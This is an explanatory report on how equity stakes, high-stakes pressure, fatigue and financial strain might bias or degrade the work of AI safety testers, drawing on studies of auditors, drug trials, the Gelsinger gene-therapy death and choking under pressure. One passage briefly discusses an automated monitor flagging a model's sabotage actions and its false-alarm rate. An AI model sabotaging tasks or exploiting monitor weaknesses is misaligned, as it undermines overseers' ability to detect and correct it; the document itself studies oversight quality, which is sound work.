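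A later version shows when the bias arises. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, guesses differed by about $18,500 and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. People seem to have read the file differently once they knew which side they were on, and had trouble undoing that reading. Employees at an AI company are like the people who knew their roles first, since they usually hold stock before they see the test results.

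Trained professionals can show this bias too. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but that difference was not statistically significant.

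The effect is modest, but the auditors had no real client and nothing to gain. They also had good reason to guard against bias, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after it was convicted of obstructing justice.

Two further experiments, with members of the public instead of auditors, tested whether people could drop the bias when they were paid to be accurate. In each experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a fictional company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients, then privately told the experimenters what they really thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if this private estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of professors had estimated.

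| | First sale experiment | Second sale experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average private estimate, sellers' agents | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Average private estimate, buyers' agents | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Gap between them | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Gap that the agents themselves put down to their roles | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

The agents knew that their roles had influenced them, but greatly underestimated how much. They also could not tell good estimates from bad ones. In the second sale experiment, 57% of the agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of all the agents' estimates were.

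In the first sale experiment, the way agents were paid had no significant effect on their private estimates, which complicates the argument that stock biases safety work. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client to reward them afterwards. Being on a side was enough to bias their estimates. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who take a side out of loyalty are more likely to change their beliefs to match than people who do it for money, who can tell themselves that money is the reason.

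The experiment was a weak test of money's effect, though. Each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents, and when an agent's pay depended on the price, a $5 million change in the price changed that pay by only $2.50. The result is not good evidence that a $10 million stake has no effect.

Still, the result suggests that taking away an employee's stock would remove only part of the bias. Her manager, her colleagues and perhaps her sense of mission would still push her towards releasing the model. But loyalty may also make a tester more cautious, despite her shares, if she thinks of herself as the public's agent inside the company or if her team takes pride in breaking models.

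Moore and colleagues also doubt that tougher penalties would help much. Penalties are based on the assumption that people choose to be biased. They are distant and uncertain, while the wishes of a client in the same room are immediate. The investors who would suffer from a bad audit are strangers to the auditor, and the people a dangerous AI system might harm are at least as remote from the person testing it.

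### What medical research adds

Clinical trials involve much larger sums, and researchers have studied them for decades. As in safety evaluations, the people who run them often have ties to the company whose product is being tested. Trials have better protections against bias than most AI tests: patients are randomly assigned, and researchers often register the main outcome in advance.

Most of the evidence concerns who paid for a medical study. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard quality checks did not reveal the cause of the difference. The company-sponsored studies did no worse on them, and did better on blinding, which means keeping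 people from knowing which patients get which treatment.

The conclusions of these studies also matched their results less often than in other studies. That looks like biased interpretation, since the studies reported their results openly, but this finding comes from only six papers.

In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effect of researchers' personal gain from that of company funding. They took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 and searched for payments, jobs, stock and patents that linked each trial's first and last authors to the manufacturer. The drug succeeded in 78% of the trials with such a tie and 52% of those without. Adjusted for industry funding, the odds of success were still about 3.6 times as high with a tie.

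However, only 10% of those investigators owned stock. Most of the ties were payments such as consulting and speaking fees, which do not depend directly on the result. The comparison also included too few trials without industry funding to show whether personal ties mattered in them, though those trials would have been the most informative. *The ties that bind*, an editorial by Lundh and Bero, notes that earlier studies of trial authors' ties had conflicting results, partly because authors with ties often run trials that industry pays for.

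The closest evidence on equity is *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017), which examined 509 trials in three leading medical journals. In 81 of them, at least one author declared stock in the funding company. The treatment succeeded in 75% of those trials and in 40% of the rest. In a statistical model that included stock, employment, fees, grants and funding source, only stock still predicted success, with odds about 3.5 times as high.

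This is what we would expect if equity biased researchers more than other payments do, but the model is fragile. All but seven of the 81 trials had purely commercial funding, and many company employees own stock, so the statistics can't cleanly separate the effect of equity from the effects of the funding and employment that often come with it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with an author who worked in the industry and 79% of those without one. An earlier study of major heart trials found no link between authors' declared interests and results.

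### Whether companies just back better drugs

A rival explanation is that companies put their money and staff into the drugs most likely to work. Investigators may also buy stock in a company, or agree to advise it, because early results impressed them. Good drugs would then attract financial ties without those ties biasing anyone. Ahn and colleagues say their study can't show causation.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) tested this explanation by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs that had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over its comparators was 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved.

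The rival explanation was partly right, since companies did fund more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors. But Oostrom compared trials of the same two drugs, so neither practice can explain the 49%.

Most of that difference came from publication bias, meaning that trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. Differences in dose, length and the patients enrolled explained very little. This makes the study weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it first appears, because a company may knowingly withhold a disappointing trial, and the scientists who ran it may have judged it fairly. For AI, the closest parallel is a developer's choice of which safety tests to publish. Oostrom's data provide little evidence about how an individual tester interprets a result.

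A financial interest doesn't always bias results in the product's favour. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared research on cholesterol-lowering drugs done before human trials. The average effect was nearly three times as large in studies without industry sponsorship as in those funded only by industry, though only three studies were in the second group. One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if it overestimates a drug's effect, while a university scientist gets a better paper from a striking result. If so, AI developers are likely to test more honestly when deciding what to fix than when deciding whether to release a finished model.

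### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Diet and medication generally kept it under control. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers infused his liver with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. The trial was meant to find a safe dose, and he did not expect to benefit. He died four days after the infusion from a massive immune reaction to the virus.

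James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, was the trial's sponsor and one of its investigators. Steinbrook (2008), in *The Gelsinger Case*, reports that Wilson and his immediate family owned 30% of Genovo, a company he had helped found, which had the rights to market his discoveries. Genovo also gave his institute more than $4 million a year. When the university approved the arrangement, its documents implied that Wilson's stake was worth about $30 million. In August 2000, another company agreed to buy Genovo and pay Wilson in stock then worth about $13.5 million, but the stock's price soon collapsed and he may have received much less.

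A university committee had already asked in 1995 how Wilson could make impartial decisions about research in which he had a financial interest. It made his shares non-voting and kept him off Genovo's scientific advisory board. These conditions reduced his control over the company, but he still stood to gain just as much if the research succeeded.

After the death, investigators and regulators found fault with several safety decisions:

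- Gelsinger's liver was working below the minimum level for entry on the day of the infusion.
- Some earlier volunteers had suffered liver damage serious enough that the trial's own rules required a halt, but the researchers carried on and did not immediately tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
- They were also slow to tell the FDA about monkeys that had developed liver failure at higher doses, some of which died.
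- They changed the trial plan several times without notifying the FDA, and did not make an agreed change that would have excluded more people at risk of liver damage.
- They did not tell volunteers about the monkey deaths or the serious side effects in earlier patients.

Someone could easily have explained away the warnings. The monkeys that fell gravely ill had received roughly 15 times Gelsinger's dose for their weight, and monkeys at his dose had shown only minor liver effects. The side effects in the 17 earlier volunteers had passed. Anyone who wanted the trial to continue could have found all this reassuring, including an enthusiastic scientist who owned no shares.

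Nobody has shown that Wilson's stake caused any of these decisions. He said financial gain "played no role in any clinical decisions", and the university said he took no part in recruiting or treating patients. He did work on the trial's design, the changes to its plan and the analysis of results. The family's lawsuit ended in a private settlement and the federal government's case also settled, so no court weighed the evidence. The government's allegations, listed in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), concern misleading reports, a failure to stop the trial and inadequate consent, not Wilson's equity. The university and a partner hospital paid just over $1 million between them, the researchers accepted restrictions on their work, and none of them admitted wrongdoing.

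The researchers also had other motives. A successful gene therapy would have brought them great scientific credit, and they hoped to save babies with the severe form of the disease. Poor reporting was not unusual in the field either. When the National Institutes of Health reminded gene therapy researchers that they had to report serious harms, it soon received nearly 700 reports, including some of deaths that occurred before Gelsinger's. To show that equity made the difference, we would need evidence that researchers without it reported harms more promptly or stopped sooner, and no one seems to have made that comparison.

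The victim's father, Paul Gelsinger, nevertheless blames the financial conflicts. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, he writes that they led to "a blindness on the part of all parties" to the dangers, and that "These were not bad men". This describes motivated reasoning well, whether or not it is what happened.

### Where an AI evaluation leaves room for judgement

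The gene therapy team had numerical limits on who could enter the trial and a written rule for stopping it, but testers in an AI evaluation often have fewer such rules to follow.

What a tester finds can depend on the number of attempts. If a model can complete a step of a cyberattack in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing no success. With 500 tries, that chance falls below 1%. A model may also fail because the tester gave it a poor prompt or a broken tool. A tester who is worried about the model will probably fix the problem and try again, but one who hopes the model is safe may record a failure and move on.

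Thresholds leave room for judgement even when a company sets them in advance. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can solve half of 40 hacking problems. It solves 14 (35%) on a typical attempt, but 22 (55%) at least once in ten attempts. Someone who thinks real attackers would try repeatedly should use the higher figure, and someone who thinks they would be caught after one failure should use the lower. Both views are defensible, so the company should choose how to count before anyone sees the scores.

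Someone then has to interpret the borderline cases, and experts may disagree about, for example, whether a model's advice on a pathogen would help a beginner. A report's figures can all be accurate and its summary still too reassuring, much as the company-sponsored medical studies sometimes drew conclusions that their results did not support.

Small biases can add up when a warning has to pass through several people. If each of five people would pass on a genuine warning 95% of the time, it reaches the top 77% of the time. If a slight preference for good news lowers each person's rate to 90%, the warning reaches the top only 59% of the time, even though none of the five would have much reason to feel biased.

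These examples show that bias could affect an evaluation, but not that it does or that stock is the cause. Some AI researchers have an interest in overstating danger, since an alarming discovery can make a tester's reputation or bring an outside group attention and grants. A company tester with both valuable stock and professional pride has reasons to err in either direction, and we can't tell from the medical evidence which would be stronger.

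As of 2026, no study appears to have isolated the effect of personal equity on AI researchers' findings or risk estimates. Comparing company researchers with academics would not isolate this effect, because company staff also have access to unreleased models and answer to different managers. Ahn and colleagues could count financial ties because medical journals ask authors to declare them. AI developers' safety reports do not generally state how much stock testers own, so outsiders can't yet compare the testers' findings on that basis.

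## Whether very large rewards make careful work worse

A large reward could make someone worse at safety work without biasing them. A tester who wants the right answer, whatever it is, could be so anxious or distracted under the pressure to perform that she misreads a log, forgets an obvious attack or can't think of a less obvious one.

Bias causes errors that favour the profitable conclusion, whereas pressure should cause both false alarms and missed dangers. These two kinds of error would not affect a release equally, though. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 transcripts contain a real sign of danger. A tester who spots 90% of these signs finds 18, and one who spots 70% finds 14. If colleagues recheck only the alarming results, they will remove any false alarms but won't find the signs the tester missed. Poor work therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is, even when the tester has no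 stake in that result.

### Why trying harder can backfire

On simple tasks, such as filling envelopes, people who try harder usually get more done. But on tasks that depend on skill, people sometimes do worse than their ability would predict, which psychologists call "choking under pressure". In *Choking on the Money* (2009), a brain-imaging study, people caught high-value rewards in a computerised maze less often than low-value ones. The paper lists three broad explanations for choking.

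Distraction is the simplest explanation for why very large rewards might make careful work worse. Thoughts about the reward take up working memory, which leaves less for the task. An engineer working out how an attacker could move through a network would be vulnerable to this because she has to keep many steps in mind.

Conscious monitoring can disrupt skills that people have practised until they are automatic. A golfer who starts to think about each part of the swing may swing less fluently. Little safety-relevant work is automatic, so this explanation probably matters less for AI companies than for sport.

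The third explanation is excessive motivation. On this view, performance improves as a person becomes more alert, then declines once they are too agitated. This pattern is called the Yerkes–Dodson law, after a 1908 experiment with animals and electric shocks. Strong motivation also tends to narrow attention, which makes it harder to find answers that require an unusual connection. Red-teaming often requires such connections, because the most useful attack may be one that nobody has tried.

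### The experiment in rural India

The best-known evidence that very high pay can harm performance is *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009). The researchers ran their main experiment in rural India, where they could afford to offer sums that were very large for the participants. The 2005 working paper gives the details.

Each of 87 residents played six games individually. The researchers randomly assigned them to a maximum payment of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. Players received the full amount for a "very good" score, half for a "good" score and nothing otherwise. Average monthly spending per person in rural India was then 495 rupees, so someone in the 400-rupee group who scored "very good" in all six games would have earned nearly five months' spending in one session.

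The table shows the percentage of players who reached the "very good" level.

| Game | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting nine metal pieces into a frame | 25.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Repeating a sequence of coloured lights | 32.1% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Recalling the last three digits of a list | 42.9% | 36.7% | 20.7% |
| Steering a ball through a maze | 21.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Throwing balls at a target | 10.7% | 23.3% | 6.9% |
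| Rolling a ball up two rods | 21.4% | 20.0% | 3.5% |
| Average | 25.6% | 22.2% | 6.3% |

Multiplying the payment by ten made little difference, but multiplying it by ten again cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. Players offered the most earned 19.5% of the money available to them, compared with about 36% in the other two groups. Ariely and colleagues had expected high pay to help with the two memory games, which mainly need concentration, but it didn't.

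The experiment was small, with about 29 people in each group. Only three of the six games showed a statistically significant fall in earnings in the top group when each game was considered separately. The games were unfamiliar and lasted minutes, and the participants had an average of 5.6 years of education. People who have practised a task for years may react differently to a large reward.

A second experiment, with 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), addressed some of these concerns. The students had four minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to 10 in a series of grids, and four minutes to alternate between pressing two keys as many times as they could. Each student did both tasks for up to $30 and again for up to $300. For the larger reward, students did better at key-pressing but worse at adding. If this holds more generally, a large reward might lead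 a tester to run 500 attempts instead of 50 but make her worse at interpreting the results.

Pressure also came from being watched. In a third experiment, 39 students at the University of Chicago solved word puzzles for 33 cents each, sometimes privately and sometimes standing in front of the group. They solved an average of 1.16 out of three in private and 0.67 in public. A tester who has to defend an unwelcome finding in front of senior colleagues may face similar pressure even if she owns no stock.

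### Later results are mixed

Macera (2025), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, repeated the adding task with 293 students in Chile. The high payment was again ten times the low one, and a student could earn about $300, roughly a month's pay as a research assistant. Students who had answered a general advertisement and had little practice solved 6% fewer grids when offered the high payment, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 40% of these students did better when more money was at stake.

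Other students, recruited with a flyer that asked whether they were fast at adding up numbers, solved 12% more grids for the high payment. A third group, who could practise for up to 20 minutes first, solved 9% more. Both increases were statistically significant. These two groups are probably a better guide to AI companies' testers than the first group, because the companies select testers carefully and give them far more than 20 minutes of practice. But the task required no creativity, and at most a third of the students who signed up for the adding task solved the ten grids they needed to earn anything for it.

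A much larger experiment tested judgement instead of speed. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave reasoning problems to 1,236 university students in Nairobi. They offered some students $130 for a correct answer, more than a typical month's income in the group, and others $1.30. The students offered $130 took about 40% longer, so they were evidently trying. They were no more accurate on five of the six types of problem, and somewhat more accurate on the sixth, which used questions with a tempting wrong answer.

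In one of the problems, students had to work out how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive scan, given that 1% of women have it and that the scan flags 80% of those who do and 9.6% of those who don't. The answer is about 8%, but people usually guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. Someone who investigates alarms from an automated AI monitor needs the same reasoning. If 1% of a model's actions are sabotage and the monitor has the same error rates as the scan, about 92% of its alarms are false.

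Very high stakes did not make the Nairobi students perform worse under pressure, but did not stop them from making mistakes either. This counts against a common defence of large stakes, that people with so much to lose will take care to get the answer right. Enke and colleagues also asked for predictions from 68 economists and students, who expected performance to improve by 25% when pay rose from ordinary to very high.

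The prominence of a reward may matter as well as its size. *Mapping the dose–response relationship between monetary reward and cognitive performance* (2023) reports experiments with 254 people in which larger rewards generally made participants better at switching between tasks. But when the cash lay on the table in front of them, a medium reward improved their performance and an extreme one worsened it. Publicly traded shares, whose price employees can check all day, are perhaps more like cash on the table than private shares valued twice a year.

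### Professionals who face pressure for a living

Evidence from professional golf suggests that very large rewards can make highly trained people perform slightly worse. In *The impact of pressure on performance*, Hickman and Metz (2015) examined 23,596 putts on the last hole of tournaments and calculated how much prize money depended on each. After allowing for the putt's distance, the course and the player's usual performance, they found that every additional $10,000 lowered the chance of success by 0.18 percentage points. With $100,000 at stake, a golfer who would otherwise make 60 out of 100 putts would make about 58.

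The effect was more than twice as large for the quarter of players with the lowest career earnings, and much smaller for those in the top half. Rich players may care less about another $10,000, but they also tend to be better and more experienced, so the data can't separate these explanations. The estimated effect was largest for putts of 5 to 10 feet, which players make about half the time, but the difference between distances was not statistically significant.

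Professional darts players show the opposite pattern. Deutscher, Ötting and colleagues (2018), in *Very Highly Skilled Individuals Do Not Choke Under Pressure*, analysed 23,192 throws by 83 professionals and found that nearly all of them did better under pressure. They argue that many earlier studies tested people on unfamiliar tasks, or used sports in which an opponent, the weather or tiredness affects the result. They also suggest that people who choke tend to choose other professions. People who choke may avoid AI safety work too, but AI companies have fewer chances to discover which of their staff cope badly, because a tester who misses a dangerous ability may never find out, whereas a darts player learns within a second whether a throw was good.

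Researchers have not found a general rule for how pressure affects performance. *Performance Under Pressure*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Irvine, combined the results of many experiments and found that pressure sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and that none of the factors researchers had proposed could predict which. *How Does Stakes-Based Pressure Affect Performance?* (2025), a review of sport and other work, describes the evidence for the Yerkes–Dodson pattern outside the laboratory as limited. People evidently do choke under pressure, but the large fall in performance in the Indian experiment is a poor estimate of what a large reward would do to a trained professional.

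### Who at an AI company has a fortune riding on one task

The participants in these experiments knew that the next few minutes would decide what they earned. Employees who hold company stock are rarely in that position. At the IPO price, an Anthropic employee with $10 million in stock owned roughly 1/110,000 of the company's outstanding shares. If a week of exceptionally good work raised the company's value by $1 million, that employee's stock would gain about $9, which is too little to make most people perform worse under pressure.

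The link between work and reward is much closer for the people who decide on a release. A founder with $20 billion in stock gains or loses $20 million when the share price moves by 0.1%, and a decision to launch or delay a major model could easily move it by more. Unlike a golfer making a putt, the founder has days or weeks to think and colleagues to consult. The golfers' results also suggest that people who are already rich and used to pressure suffer less from it.

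Some junior staff face a different kind of direct link between their work and their wealth, because one mistake can destroy far more value than one success creates. If an engineer with a $10 million holding left a gap that let criminals steal a model, and the share price fell by 5%, the engineer would lose $500,000. Medical Xpress (2012) reports an experiment at the California Institute of Technology in which the participants who most disliked losses did worst when the stakes were high, and their performance began to decline at a lower level of reward. Engineers with only hours to contain a security breach are probably in the situation closest to the experiment, though they would also have other reasons to feel pressure, such as their reputation and the harm a thief could do.

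Most testers are in neither position. If a large reward makes their work worse, it is more likely to do so by distracting them in general than by making them nervous about a particular test.

### Worrying about paper wealth

Some employees at AI companies seem to be preoccupied with their money. *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (The News International, August 2026) reported that clients anxiously asked wealth advisers in nearly every meeting what would happen to their money if AI turned out to be a bubble. Nicholas Garcia of Compound Planning said, "The dollar amounts have gotten so big, so fast." Technology clients at Mercer Advisors worried most about having so much of their wealth in one company. About half the clients of Tidemark Financial Partners wanted less exposure to technology, while the other half were preparing to buy more if prices crashed.

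Garcia estimated that only about 5% of these clients were true panic sellers, and said that a much larger group had quietly planned to sell at particular prices. Such a plan may reduce distraction, because the employee no longer has to decide each day whether to sell. The reports also come from people who sell financial advice and who meet the employees worried enough to ask for it. They contain no evidence on whether anyone read a test result less carefully.

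Their clients have since had more reason to worry. In *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, Landymore (2026) describes a weeks-long sell-off in technology stocks. Anthropic went public during that sell-off, and its shares fell about 16% from their first-day close to 24 November.

Falling share prices can affect people's health within hours. *Worrying about the Stock Market* (Engelberg and Parsons, 2016) compared daily stock returns with admissions to every hospital in California from 1983 to 2011. According to the 2013 working paper, a market fall of about 1.5% raised admissions by 0.26% over the next two days, or about 30 extra patients across the state given an average of 11,665 admissions a day. The effect was roughly twice as large for mental health conditions such as anxiety and panic disorder, and nearly all of it appeared on the day of the fall.

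On 19 October 1987, when the US market fell by almost 25%, hospital admissions rose by more than 5%. They stayed high the next day, even though the market recovered about half its loss. A fall in the market had twice the effect on admissions if the market had also fallen the day before.

This speed suggests that worry was the cause, since people don't become too poor to buy food or medicine in an afternoon. Engelberg and Parsons found effects from both local and distant companies, which suggests that some people feared for their savings and others for their jobs.

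Hospital records miss people who are only distracted at their desks, so a market fall probably affects many more than 30 people. An AI company employee may also be more exposed than an ordinary Californian investor, because their savings and their job depend on the same company, whose stock can move ten times as far in a day. But someone whose holding falls from $10 million to $8 million can still pay for everything they need. The study shows that market losses distress some people, but it did not measure anyone's work. A useful follow-up would test whether engineers at a listed AI company make more mistakes on days when its stock falls sharply, and whether contractors without stock do too.

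### Long hours and short deadlines

Tiredness may harm careful work more than nerves do. In the summer of 2025, Wired reported that many OpenAI employees were working 80 hours a week and that the company planned to shut down for most of a week to let them recover. A few months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its new models, after once allowing months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

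Extra hours can't fully make up for a short deadline. A tester who works 80 hours in one week has half as much time as one who works four 40-hour weeks, and is more tired when she interprets the results.

The best evidence on fatigue and errors comes from hospitals. In a 2004 trial in intensive care units, the sleep researcher Christopher Landrigan and colleagues compared junior doctors on their traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, with doctors on a schedule with shorter shifts and fewer weekly hours. Doctors on the traditional schedule made 36% more serious errors. Doctors in both groups, like AI testers, had to notice unusual signs among a lot of routine information, although few testers regularly stay awake all night.

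A larger trial that Landrigan and colleagues published in 2020 found the reverse. Serious errors increased when hospitals abolished the very long shifts. The doctors on shorter shifts had to look after more patients at once, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor. An AI company that sends its testers home earlier but keeps the same deadline and the same number of tests might therefore gain nothing.

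Private wealth is probably not the main cause of the rush. The outside groups in the Financial Times report had as little time as the employees, even though developers do not normally pay outside groups in stock. A company that fears losing customers to a rival would set the same deadline even if it paid everyone a flat salary. An employee also gains very little money from working overtime, as in the $9 example, unless managers give the next stock grants to people who work long hours.

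But the people who set the deadlines often own a lot of stock, which gives them a personal reason to want to beat a rival. Timing could help separate the effect of competition from that of private wealth. If companies shorten their tests when a competitor is about to launch a similar model, competition is the more likely explanation. If they also shorten them in the weeks before employees can sell shares, when no rival is about to launch, private wealth is probably part of the cause.

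## How money worries affect researchers' work

Financial strain is worry and distraction caused by debts, bills or an insecure income. Researchers who can't pay a bill, or don't know whether they will have an income in six months, have a more pressing problem than people who are upset by a fall in a company's share price but remain very rich. Financial strain depends on whether people have cash when a payment is due, so an employee with $5 million in stock can suffer from it while a colleague with a modest but secure salary does not.

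Money worries could lower the quality of safety work. A tester who keeps thinking about an overdue loan has less attention for the transcript she is reading, and if the loan keeps her awake at night, she will also be tired. Money worries may also change which projects researchers choose. A researcher whose grant ends in six months has good reason to avoid a slow or risky project, even if she is thinking clearly.

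Money worries could also make people work harder, either to keep their jobs or to earn back what they have lost. Theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

### Paying workers a few days early

In the best experiment on financial strain at work, Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) hired 408 men in rural Odisha, India, to stitch leaves into disposable plates for restaurants (*Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*). The job lasted two weeks, in a season when farm work was scarce, and paid a daily wage plus three rupees per plate. Most of the men had debts, and on a typical day about half of all the men worried about money while working.

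The researchers randomly varied when the men were paid. After a small payment on the first day, the control group got the rest of their pay on day 12. The other group got what they had earned so far on day 8 or 9, and the rest on day 12. The early payment averaged more than 1,400 rupees, close to a month's usual wages in that season. Being paid early made the men almost no richer, since repaying a loan four days sooner saved them less than two rupees in interest, but it gave them cash when they needed it. In the three days after the early payment, about 58% of the men who received it repaid part of a debt, compared with 18% of the control group.

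From the day after the payment, the men who had been paid early produced 6.9% more than the control group. They also seem to have worked more carefully. Without telling the workers, staff counted the leaves and stitches in each plate, and the pairs of holes left where someone had removed a misplaced stitch. An index of lapses based on these counts fell by 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how much results normally vary), a small change that was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among the poorer workers, lapses fell by 0.13 standard deviations and output rose by 0.20, and both changes were significant.

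In a separate experiment with 150 of the workers, each extra rupee per plate raised output slightly but did not change the number of mistakes. Kaur and colleagues explain this with a model in which output depends on effort, which workers can choose, and automatic attention, which they can't. In the model, a higher piece rate increases effort, while relief from money worries increases attention. If the same is true of AI testers, a bonus might lead a worried tester to run more tests without making her better at noticing what they show.

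Gratitude to the employer is an unlikely explanation. The men learned on day 5 when they would be paid, and those due to be paid early did not work faster until the money arrived. Better food is also an unlikely explanation, because the improvement came overnight and the employer provided the food at work.

The size of the effect is weak evidence about AI researchers, because these men had under five years of schooling on average and most would have struggled to find four days' wages in an emergency. But timing may matter for researchers too. The men knew exactly when their money was coming, and this did not help them until they had it. An employee who knows she can sell her stock next year may be no less worried about a bill due this month.

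### Inventors who lost housing wealth

Inventors at American companies are much more like AI researchers. *Do Household Wealth Shocks Affect Productivity?* (Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend, 2021) examines what happened to inventors' work when house prices collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The working paper version covers 162,011 inventors at 31,327 firms, who had each applied for at least one patent in the three years before the crisis. Among those whose career histories the researchers could find, 97% had a bachelor's degree and 28% had a PhD. Computer hardware and software was the most common field.

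The researchers compared inventors who worked at the same firm and lived in the same metropolitan area but owned homes in different zip codes. They also allowed for how many patents each person had produced before the crisis. Simply comparing regions would have been misleading, because a firm in a badly hit area might invent less after losing customers or credit.

From 2008 to 2012, the quarter of inventors whose local house prices fell most produced about 6% fewer patents than the quarter whose prices fell least. Later patents cited their work about 5% less. At listed companies, their patents were worth about 15% less in total, judging by share price moves when the patents were granted. The worst-hit tenth of inventors produced about 9% fewer patents.

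The inventors with larger losses also changed the kind of projects they chose. They were less likely to patent in a technology new to their firm, and their patents combined ideas from fewer fields. This was also true of those who stayed with the same employer throughout, so unemployment and moves to less inventive firms don't explain the change.

The effect was strongest for inventors who had bought their homes in 2004 or later. They had paid boom prices and had little time to build up equity, so they were more likely to owe more than their homes were worth. The effect was also stronger for specialists in less common technologies, who would have had more trouble finding another job. These inventors were most at risk of losing their homes, which suggests that the danger of default mattered more than the loss of wealth.

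House price rises between 2002 and 2007 had no significant effect on inventors' output. Bernstein and colleagues call this evidence "by no means definitive", but it fits the same explanation, since extra wealth does little for someone who was never in danger of default. If that explanation is right, employers can protect research quality by keeping researchers out of serious financial trouble, and making them rich would not improve it further.

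The study can't show that worry was the cause. Inventors who were short of money may have stopped paying for childcare or cleaning, for example, leaving them less time and energy for work. People also choose where to live, and those in the worst-hit neighbourhoods might have become less productive anyway. The results were similar, though, when the researchers compared inventors of the same age, education or seniority.

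Patents also measure new ideas rather than errors, so the results are more relevant to someone looking for new ways to attack a model than to someone checking its logs. A 6% drop would mean that a team found 47 new attacks instead of 50. The shift towards familiar projects might do more damage, because a team that sticks to known methods may miss a whole class of attack.

### How far money worries impair thinking

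The results from Odisha fit scarcity theory. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the economists who ran that experiment, developed the theory with the psychologist Eldar Shafir. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* divides it into two claims. The first, which researchers call a "bandwidth tax", is that a shortage of money takes up mental capacity. The second, "tunneling", is that people concentrate on the shortage and neglect other things that matter.

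In the best-known study, *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues asked people at a New Jersey shopping mall to think about how they would handle a financial problem, such as a car repair, and then tested their reasoning and self-control. When the repair cost $150, richer and poorer people did about equally well. When it cost $1,500, only the poorer half did much worse. The difference was equivalent to about 13 IQ points, or to losing a night's sleep.

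"Poorer" here meant in the lower half of a group whose median household income was about $70,000, so most were not destitute. Because reading about an imaginary repair bill isn't the same as owing money, Mani and colleagues also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in southern India before and after the harvest. These farmers are paid once a year.

| | Before harvest | After harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Had pawned belongings in the past 15 days | 78% | 4% |
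| Had outstanding loans | 99% | 13% |
| Reasoning puzzles solved, out of 10 | 4.35 | 5.45 |
| Time taken on a test of self-control | 146 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Errors on that test | 5.93 | 5.16 |

The results were similar for 316 farmers who had already harvested their crop but had not yet been paid when they took the earlier test, so physical tiredness and uncertainty about the crop are unlikely to explain the difference. Practice might explain some of the fall in errors, but farmers who first took the tests after the harvest did about as well on the puzzles as those taking them again.

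Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, looked for the same effect in the United States and did not find it. They randomly assigned 3,821 people with household incomes of $40,000 or less to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. In the larger of their two studies, people spent about 48% less before payday than after. Yet those surveyed before payday were no slower and made no more errors on the self-control test that the farmers had taken. The study was large enough to detect an effect a tenth as big as the one in India.

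The one difference before payday was that people in the smaller study were more inclined to take money immediately instead of waiting for a larger sum. But they were no more inclined to put off work when choosing between a shorter survey soon and a longer one later, so Carvalho and colleagues concluded that these people were short of cash but thinking no less clearly.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Americans who are paid about once a month know how to get through the last few days before payday, while nearly all the farmers had loans and most had pawned belongings. Kaur and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ in how poor the participants were, how much the money relieved their worries, or what the researchers measured. In a later paper, *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, Mani and colleagues argue that mental load does rise as payday approaches.

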